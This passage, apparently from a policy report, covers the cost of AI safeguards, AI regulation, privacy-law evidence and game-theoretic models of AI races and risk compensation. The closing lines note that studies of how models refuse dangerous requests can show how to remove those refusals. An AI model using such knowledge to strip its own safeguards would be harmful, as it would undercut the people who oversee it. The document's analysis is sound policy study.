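The first two rows come from Aas and colleagues, most of whom helped to create Let's Encrypt. The last two come from an independent team, Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2017). For *No domain left behind*, they took a year of Let's Encrypt's certificates from the public logs and used records of internet addresses to identify each site's host. They found that 98 per cent of the domains were outside the million most popular, and that over 90 per cent of the domains at hosting companies were on shared servers, the cheapest kind of hosting.

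The scan shows that not everyone who obtains a safeguard uses it. Of the 25,000 names Aertsen and colleagues sampled, 11 per cent used a certificate from another supplier and 9 per cent didn't support encryption. The true rate of use was probably higher than 63 per cent, because some certificates protect email or internal systems that the scan couldn't detect. But another early study, *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis and colleagues, 2016), found that only 54 per cent of domains used the certificates they had obtained. If a third or more of the people who download a fully automatic tool don't end up with a working safeguard, the share will probably be higher for a guard model that needs a policy and a threshold.

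Much of the growth came from hosting companies that obtained certificates for their customers, so website owners didn't need to know about HTTPS. In September 2016, Automattic (which owns WordPress.com), OVH and Shopify hosted 47 per cent of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. All three had announced that they would obtain certificates for their customers. By 2019, about 200 hosting companies had built this into their services, and one plug-in for cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage websites, obtained certificates for about half of all the domain names covered.

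Small organisations also obtained certificates themselves. Aertsen and colleagues identified 14,000 organisations hosting domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, and 9,000 had five such domains or fewer. Automatic provision can't explain all the certificate use at the large hosts either. Aas and colleagues estimate that the largest providers that encrypt every customer's site account for 34 per cent of Let's Encrypt's names.

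It is less certain how much of the rise in encryption Let's Encrypt caused. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance had already pushed technology companies towards encryption. Browsers then began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, which gave owners a reason to switch even if they had to pay for a certificate. Aas and colleagues mention this pressure but don't measure its effect. They also found that 75 per cent of the consistently popular sites now using Let's Encrypt had previously had HTTPS through another supplier. Those sites were already protected and only gained a cheaper certificate. Most of the less popular sites were new to HTTPS, so the effect was probably largest among the small sites that free certificates were meant to help.

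### Why AI safeguards are harder to give away

Let's Encrypt cut the fixed part of the safety tax almost to zero for many websites. The running cost and the lost usefulness were already tiny, because encryption adds very little computing and doesn't make a website less useful to its visitors. Many AI filters have higher running costs and reduce usefulness more.

A certificate is also standard. The same kind works for a bakery's website and a newspaper's, and a program can check that it is valid without any information about either business. A safety filter, however, has to suit the product it is used in. A homework tutor's filter, for example, has to allow a question about how the body absorbs alcohol and block one about how to hide drinking from a parent. Subsidised computing doesn't help a developer decide where to draw that line.

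The closest equivalent in AI would be a model host that switches on a filter for every customer. This could protect the users of thousands of small products at once, as hosting companies did for websites. It would suit safeguards that most products need in the same form, but it would work less well where products need different settings. A filter strict enough for a children's tutor would frustrate users of a medical reference tool.

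Even if every website used encryption, that would guarantee only that connections are private, not that the sites are honest. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, now encrypt their connections with HTTPS. A free guard model could give the same false reassurance.

The pressure browsers put on websites to use encryption would be the hardest part to copy. A browser can detect when a website has no encryption and warn users before they type a password. Parents can't see whether an AI homework tutor's filter is switched on, so the company loses no customers by leaving it off.

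## Legal duties to adopt safety measures

A law can put pressure on developers when customers can't. A mandate is a legal duty to use a safety measure, run a test or document the result. It can influence developers who ignore free tools and credits, because it penalizes them for doing nothing.

### How a mandate changes the decision

Left to itself, a developer adopts a method only if the cost, F + cN + U, is no more than its safety budget, B. (F is the fixed cost, c the cost per use, N the number of uses and U the lost usefulness.) A mandate adds a penalty for not adopting, so the developer now adopts if

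F + cN + U ≤ B + qL

where q is the chance that a regulator catches it and L is what it then loses.

Suppose the invented startup, which earns $200,000 a year and could buy a hosted classifier for $18,500, has a safety budget of $5,000. For many breaches of the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that smaller companies face whichever is lower, which for this startup would be $6,000. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it, the startup would save money by skipping the classifier and paying the fine. An order to take the product off the market is a much stronger threat, because a 10 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in revenue is an expected loss of $20,000, enough to justify buying the classifier. Capping fines protects small companies from ruin, but it leaves the mandate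 with little force unless regulators are willing to remove products.

A mandate also applies to competitors, so a tutoring company with a strict filter no longer loses customers to a rival with none, which reduces U. But compliance costs differ between companies. In the invented example, the cheapest unsubsidised option costs the startup 1.85 cents per message and the large company 0.15 cents. If competition lets prices rise only by the large company's cost, the startup has to absorb the other 1.7 cents out of the 20 it earns, and might close if its profit margin is thin.

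Other companies can profit from the duty by selling help with compliance. Solicitors Journal's *EU AI Act changes complicate compliance efforts* (2026) describes one such business, ComplianceSME, which offers small firms a free assessment of their obligations and sells them record-keeping and training systems. A supplier like this can spread the cost of reading the law over many customers. However, a customer who only needs to satisfy an inspector will look for the cheapest acceptable documents, as Shlegeris's argument about developers who adopt safeguards to please someone else would predict. If inspectors read documents but never test products, firms may end up buying good documentation for filters that work poorly.

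### Europe's rules for models and products

The AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and the products that companies build with AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties on products.

The strictest product rules cover "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan as examples. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. They depend on what a product is for, so a three-person company isn't exempt. A homework tutor that only answers questions probably isn't high-risk, but one that marks exams could be. Since August 2026 the tutoring company has had to tell pupils that they are talking to an AI system, but this duty doesn't require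 it to filter dangerous answers.

Small companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept, and can scale their quality management system to their size. The 2026 amendments extended these concessions to "small mid-caps", which Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A further simplification of quality management is open only to small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises, so a startup partly owned by a larger company may not qualify. These concessions can reduce a small company's paperwork but not the work of building and testing a safeguard, because the regulation still requires the same level of protection from every company.

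The main test for whether a model counts as general-purpose is the amount of computing used to train it. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the threshold at 10²³ operations for a model that can generate language, images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* equates the threshold to training a model with about a billion parameters on a large dataset, so these duties can apply to a fairly small organisation. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter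 per token, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, less than a quarter of the threshold.

Startups that adapt someone else's model are nearly always exempt from these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that if nobody outside the original company knows how much compute was used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models. The safety fine-tuning that Huang and colleagues tested took at most two chip-hours, thousands of times less than the lower threshold.

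The duties to assess and reduce serious risks start at about 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and to tell downstream users about risks. A small developer could benefit from that information without having any duty under the code.

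### The United States, China and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold, which Chae and colleagues put at 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 4,000 times the computing used to train a *Deep Ignorance* model. Only developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million have the full set of duties, which includes publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers above the threshold with less revenue must still publish some information about their new models and report serious incidents. SB 53 also provides for CalCompute.

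New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. As of December 2026 it was not yet in force, but was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't apply to research or internal use, but they have no exemption based on revenue or computing power, so they can cover a small chatbot company. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for the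 unexpected behaviour of advanced models. A startup could therefore work hard on filtering political content and learn little about whether its product gives children dangerous advice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it regulates AI as a product, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). Companies must label AI-generated content and manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Small companies have no general exemption, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

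| Law | What decides coverage | Startup adapting an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute: 10²³ operations, with more duties from 10²⁵ | Almost always exempt |
| EU, high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Purpose of the product | Covered, with lighter paperwork |
| EU, sexual imagery, from December 2026 | What the system can readily produce | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, then $500 million in revenue | Exempt |
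| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Exempt |
| China, Interim Measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Covered if it runs such a service |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Type of content and use, or 10²⁶ operations | Covered for labelling and high-impact uses |

The duties closest to advanced safety research therefore apply to almost no under-resourced developers. This is partly deliberate, since the most dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in models that are expensive to train. Small developers more often face rules about labels, records and particular uses.

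### A safeguard duty with no size limit

One exception is the newest prohibition in the EU's AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Even a provider that never intended its system to do this breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Small companies that offer image generators have the same basic duty as large ones.

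The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Researchers have published methods for all of these. Under this text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. Publishing a better filter could therefore change the legal standard for other developers. A startup that ignored the new filter might have trouble defending its old one. A mandate like this gives developers a reason to look for published methods they can use.

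It is too early to know how well these duties work. The safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and regulators haven't yet had time to show how much they will expect from a tiny company. Testing them may also be illegal, as it is in the United States. The European text leaves room for legitimate attack testing, but only where national law provides a defence. A developer would need legal advice before testing whether its filter works.

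### Why a weak duty can make products less safe

Europe puts duties on both model makers and the companies that use their models. It might seem simpler to regulate only the finished products, where the harm occurs. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a model in which this can reduce safety. A provider makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, in this order:

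1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue. The provider will get a share δ and the specialist will get 1 − δ.
3. The provider builds the model to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises safety to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns rβ₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

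The provider's gain is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's gain is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². If either withdraws, both get nothing. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last, so sharing the work is the cheapest way to reach a given level.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company gains about 0.188.

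Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the product's current 0.50. The provider can then stop investing in safety, knowing that the specialist must meet the requirement alone or leave the market. The specialist stays, but only narrowly, because its share of the revenue is 0.245 and the work costs it 0.240. The provider's gain rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

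The fall can be larger. With these numbers, the provider does better by investing nothing whenever the specialist's minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum of 0.4 would cut safety by a fifth. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by continuing to invest, so the law changes nothing. The table shows what the equations give under different duties if the revenue split stays equal:

| Duty | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's gain | Specialist's gain |
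|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strong duty on the specialist alone raises safety, but the provider contributes only enough to keep the specialist operating, so any unexpected cost could put the specialist out of business. Adding a duty on the provider keeps safety at 1, splits the work equally, and leaves both companies better off than with no law.

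They couldn't reach this result by promising each other to do more without a law to make both promises credible. If the provider raised safety to 0.5 first, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, bringing it to 0.75. The provider would then gain 0.125, less than it gets with no agreement, so it wouldn't go first.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak duty on the specialist backfires. The range of duties that backfire is wider when the provider's share is larger. They also let the companies agree on the split after the regulator announces the law. For the 0.49 minimum, they calculate that the split that maximises the companies' joint gain gives the provider about 88 per cent of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

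A second version also lets the companies pay to improve performance. If working on safety and performance together costs less than working on them separately, duties on both companies can lead them to exceed the safety minimum and invest in performance too. If it costs more, performance suffers as the companies put their effort into meeting the minimum. Whether the duties make the product both safer and better therefore depends on which case holds, and experiments on safety fine-tuning have given mixed results.

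The model also has an awkward implication for publication, which Laufer and colleagues don't discuss. A published method that makes safety work cheaper for specialists would lower c₁. Suppose it halves c₁ while the law requires only the specialist to reach 1. The provider then cuts its contribution from 0.29 to zero. The specialist does all the work at half the cost and still makes no profit, so the provider captures the entire benefit of the published method.

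This applies best to a startup that pays for a hosted model, because the maker of a free open-weight model usually has no share of the startup's revenue to protect. The economic model also assumes that everyone complies, that both companies know each other's costs, and that providers don't compete for specialists. A provider would have less power over a startup that could switch to a safer competitor.

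Europe's two levels of duties only partly match the policy implied by the model. Upstream developers of most general-purpose models must provide documents but don't have to reach a minimum level of safety. The AI Act requires the original provider of an AI system to give documentation, warnings about known failures and technical access to a company that turns it into a high-risk product. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system may not be used that way. A startup building an exam marker could then bear the full duty without any right to the original provider's help.

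### What happened to small firms under privacy law

The evidence is better for an earlier European mandate, the privacy law GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018. It covered small companies as well as large ones and required work that many of them had never done.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper also estimated a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, which implied that the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run.

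The exits alone don't show much harm. An abandoned torch app with a dozen users counts as much as a popular one, and some apps may have left because they couldn't operate without misusing people's data. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because developers can't predict which ideas will succeed, and a few of the missing apps might have become very popular. The estimate of lost value doesn't subtract the benefits of better privacy. The law also affected the whole store, so there was no unaffected group of similar apps for comparison, and other changes to the store could explain part of the fall.

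*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share.

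By the end of 2018, the overall changes in supplier use and concentration had disappeared, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A mandate for AI filters could have a similar effect. A startup might choose a famous company's filter over a better one from a small supplier because the famous name is easier to defend to an inspector.

Neither study measured whether small companies handled data more carefully, and the startup survey by Bessen and colleagues couldn't show this either. AI mandates may cause fewer exits than privacy law did, since most apply to far fewer companies.

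### Estimates of the cost of complying

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules vary widely, even among those attributed to the European Commission. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) cites Commission assessments of hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product.

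The two estimates may cover different costs. A Commission-funded 2021 study by Renda and colleagues separated the cost for each AI system from the cost of setting up quality management for the whole company. It estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on quality management, plus about €71,000 a year. A medical device maker already has much of this in place and can spread the rest over several products, but a small startup probably has neither advantage. For a company with €200,000 in annual revenue, the lower of the two estimates would be 12 to 20 per cent of that revenue, while setting up the full quality management system would take nearly all of it or more.

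None of these sources is neutral. The Commission proposed the law and had a reason to hope the costs would be low. ACT represents app developers and campaigns for lighter duties, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple. The figures are also forecasts that nobody can yet check against companies' actual spending on compliance, because the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027. The 2021 study came before the 2026 concessions on quality management, which should lower the largest cost.

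### Exempting small developers or helping them comply

The case for exemptions rests on fixed costs. If a duty costs more than a startup's profit, the startup may close and its customers may move to a larger company, leaving the public with less choice and not necessarily a safer product. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly extend deadlines. ACT similarly says that moving a deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper.

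But a small company can do a lot of harm. Three people can run an app that makes fake nude images of thousands of schoolchildren. An exemption also removes the legal pressure from the developers who need it most, those with almost no safety budget. Exemptions based on company size can also discourage growth, since hiring one more person may sharply raise a company's compliance costs. The small mid-cap category reduces this increase but doesn't eliminate it.

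The alternative is to keep the duty and pay for part of the work. If the Commission's estimate per system is right, giving 1,000 small companies the middle of the range each would cost about €32 million. That wouldn't pay for a complete quality management system at each company, but it could pay for testing, which simplified forms don't.

European support so far consists mostly of guidance. The Commission runs a help desk and must produce the simplified documentation form, guidelines on quality management and a template for monitoring products after launch. ACT welcomed some of the changes but said that small companies still lacked a proper set of compliance tools. It also warned that there were too few approved assessors for the high-risk products that will need them. Startups could therefore face delays that free templates don't prevent.

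Regulatory sandboxes could give more practical help. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a sandbox as a supervised space where companies can test a product in real-world conditions before selling it. The main attraction for a small developer is being able to ask a regulator whether a safeguard is good enough before a mistake becomes expensive. Sandboxes require staff time from both the company and the regulator, so a sandbox that gives each company close attention can't admit many.

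The 2026 amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to create a sandbox that gives priority to small companies, but it covers only products built on the maker's own general-purpose model and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A startup that builds an exam-marking tool on someone else's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox instead. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open those, four months before the high-risk duties begin.

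## Whether wider access to safety methods lowers total risk

Sandboxes, subsidies and free tools are meant to get safety methods into more products. Even if they succeed, total risk could rise, because a method that makes each AI system safer may also lead developers to release more systems, release them sooner or build more powerful ones. Nobody has measured the net effect for AI. Most of the evidence comes from economic models, which can show the conditions under which an effect would occur but not how often those conditions hold.

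### When only careful developers adopt

One argument for putting regulation ahead of technical safety research has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
2. Careful labs develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful labs adopt more new safety methods than reckless labs do.

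If all four are true, each new safety method slows the careful labs a little more and helps the reckless ones take the lead.

The same thing can happen with everyday harm. Suppose two companies split a market equally, and the careful one causes 1 unit of harm per million users while the reckless one causes 3, for an average of 2. The careful company then adopts a method that halves its harm but makes its product slower. If it loses 5 percentage points of market share to its rival, the average falls to about 1.9. If it loses 15 points, the average rises to about 2.1. The method increases average harm if the company loses more than 10 points.

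The second premise has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind, for example by losing customers while they delay a release for more testing. But how far they fall behind depends on the method. The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers increased computing by only about 1 per cent, and ThinkSafe slightly improved one model's reasoning. Methods like these barely slow a careful lab and give a reckless lab little commercial reason to refuse them. If both companies in the example adopted such a method and halved their harm, the average would fall from 2 to 1. The argument is much stronger for long tests of dangerous capabilities, which can delay a release by weeks even if the model passes.

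The objection that reckless labs may ignore published safety methods is a better argument against relying on voluntary adoption than against publishing. Publication at least gives a reckless lab the option of adopting a careful lab's method, which it wouldn't have if the method were kept secret.

Competitors may not speed up when a careful lab slows down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm in this model that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. Rivals have to see and believe the commitment, so quietly adopting a published method wouldn't have this effect.

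*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar situation, in which three labs each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two cut their share to 35 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If all three had to slow down as much, it would fall to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the figures. The rivals' reaction also depends on the prize for winning. With three labs, rivals speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is worth less than three times what each lab would have without it.

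Polborn (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result in a model of competitors racing for a prize. The competitors all end up equally active, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels of activity can last. In such a race, a safety method does little good until the most reckless competitor wants it.

### When safer technology encourages more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a precaution has made an activity less dangerous. The company with the homework tutor might install a good filter and then open the tutor to younger children, or stop having a person review conversations. Either change would cancel some of the filter's benefit, and possibly all of it.

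*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple model for studying this question, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity, or how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

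Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team would cut its own safety to (1 − e)s to win, where s is the leader's safety, because below that it would rather lose. To stay ahead, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate this result and use it to study a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a pledge lowers e, because losing matters less if the winner has to share.

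Neither paper considers published safety methods, but the equations can. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, they give:

| What publication does | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 60% |
| Halves the cost of safety for everyone | 0.8 | 20% |
| Gives every team 0.1 of safety free | 0.4 | 60% |
| Gives every team 0.3 of safety free | 0.5 | 50% |
| Raises the second team's capability by 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

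In this model, a small safety improvement that does not slow development has no net effect on safety, because each team drops the same amount of its own safety work to go faster. A larger one helps somewhat, because the second team runs out of safety work to drop. Halving the delay caused by safety work helps much more, because the leader can then do twice as much of it with the same lead. Whether developers cut their own safety work in response to a published method therefore depends, in this model, on whether the method replaces that work or makes it faster.

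Armstrong and colleagues' model also implies that a race is safer the further behind the second team is, because a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. In the model, anything that helps the second team catch up or brings in more teams raises the risk. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

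*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) takes a different view of the second team. It models two rival states, a leader and a laggard, that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker, safer version if it knows how to make one. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk, but its rival may win first.

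Risk compensation can be severe in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back at first if each use of the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research cuts that chance to 16 per cent, both use the most powerful version immediately. With the paper's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. Even if research cut the risk of each use to 6 per cent, the overall chance would still be a little over 6 per cent. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be using the most powerful version already, so making it safer is more likely to help.

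How dangerous the laggard is depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing. Under some conditions, Stafford and colleagues reduce this to one product, ep, where e is how much the laggard fears losing and p is the chance that its weaker technology has any decisive effect, good or bad. If ep is very low, nobody takes a risk before mastering the technology. If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. If it is high, the laggard gambles with technology it doesn't understand, and helping it catch up makes a disaster less likely. A laggard with no real chance gives up, as it effectively does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two models differ on the laggard that is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win safely.

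These models are about a race for one decisive prize, and Stafford and colleagues had weapons in mind, so the results apply poorly to the company that makes the homework tutor. Any risk compensation there is likely to be smaller and easier to notice.

Two models from 2026 suggest that better safety methods can still be beneficial even if leading AI companies respond by taking more risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept working at the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. With larger improvements too, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

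Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress can encourage restraint. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a shared level of safety knowledge rises at a steady rate, g. If the leader's capability is a distance D above that level, both firms are at risk, and the leader has to pause for D/g to let safety catch up. Doubling g halves the wait, so the leader gives up less by pausing. Faster safety progress therefore lets the firms pace development under more conditions, but they may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

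The two papers differ partly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one speed and keeps to it, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Publishing a safety method raises the shared level of safety, but it doesn't show rivals what a company is developing in private.

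*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence from the choices of 338 people who played a similar game, racing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If people compensate strongly for lower risk, players with a 60 per cent maximum should have made more unsafe choices than those with a 90 per cent maximum, but there was no significant difference.

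Instead, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers hadn't planned to test either pattern, so both need confirming. People in a short game may also behave differently from a company with lawyers and investors.

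### Sharing in return for restraint

Publication helps reckless developers as much as careful ones, so a leader might do better to share only with those who agree to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study such a deal between two states. One state leads in ordinary AI, and both want to be first to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

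Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, sharing ends and the race resumes. The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition from the laggard, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research.

No court could enforce this agreement, so it lasts only if both sides expect to lose more from a race than they could gain by cheating. Whether they do depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the agreement works when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more ahead no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. When ordinary AI discoveries are less valuable, a large enough gap can prevent a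 race without any agreement, because a distant laggard gives up.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, no deal was possible at any gap between the leader and the laggard, because the leader was no longer worried enough to share. Paying the laggard to stay out can also fail where sharing technology works. The laggard falls further behind while it takes the money, and it knows the leader will stop paying once the laggard is no longer a threat.

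Each side would also have to trust the other. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the laggard can do research secretly and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In both versions, the deal still held in some cases, for example when accidents were harmful enough that secret research wasn't worth the risk.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also help explain why so few do, and some scholars reject the idea that the treaty was a trade. Civilian nuclear assistance may have been risky. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received it were more likely to pursue weapons, although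 one of these studies found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

Conditional sharing requires being able to cut off a developer who breaks a promise. A company can't do that with a method it has already published, so the method gives it no leverage. But withholding a safety method as a bargaining chip leaves people who use other companies' products without its protection until there is a deal. The model avoids this problem because the leader mainly trades useful technology rather than safeguards. A lab could do the same by publishing its safety methods freely and offering its more valuable technology only to rivals that accept limits.

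Small developers would probably get nothing from such deals. A leading lab has no reason to bargain for restraint from a three-person company that can't threaten its lead, and it could hardly negotiate with thousands of such companies.

### Methods that also improve AI or help attackers

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. The best-known disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Tsoy lists RLHF among the methods that can make a model less toxic and less willing to give unqualified advice or help with misconduct. RLHF also makes a model better at following instructions, which helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

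Critics of publishing RLHF argue that it brought money and competitors into AI and left less time to solve harder safety problems. Its defenders reply that companies badly wanted models that follow instructions and would soon have found another way to get them, perhaps one that gave people less control over how the models behave. The dispute is mostly about what would have happened if RLHF had not been published, which nobody can observe. The critics' case is weak if publication brought useful chatbots forward by two months, but much stronger if it brought them forward by three years.

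If a safety method halves the everyday harm per conversation but triples the number of conversations, total everyday harm rises by half. That may still be a good result if the extra conversations are useful, so total harm alone is a poor test of whether publishing the method was worthwhile.

The race models have conflicting implications for whether publishing work that improves capabilities raises catastrophic risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, helping the second team catch up makes the winner less safe. In Gan's model, the race disappears if all labs publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each bears the full danger of its own research, so they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. The results differ because labs can still build new leads after a single paper is published, but not when they share every finding immediately. Gan calls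 full, immediate publication an ideal that real releases don't reach, because labs publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals.

Safety research can also help attackers, since a study of how a model refuses dangerous requests may show how to remove the refusals. Keeping all such research secret would leave other developers unable to fix the weakness, so researchers often look for a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

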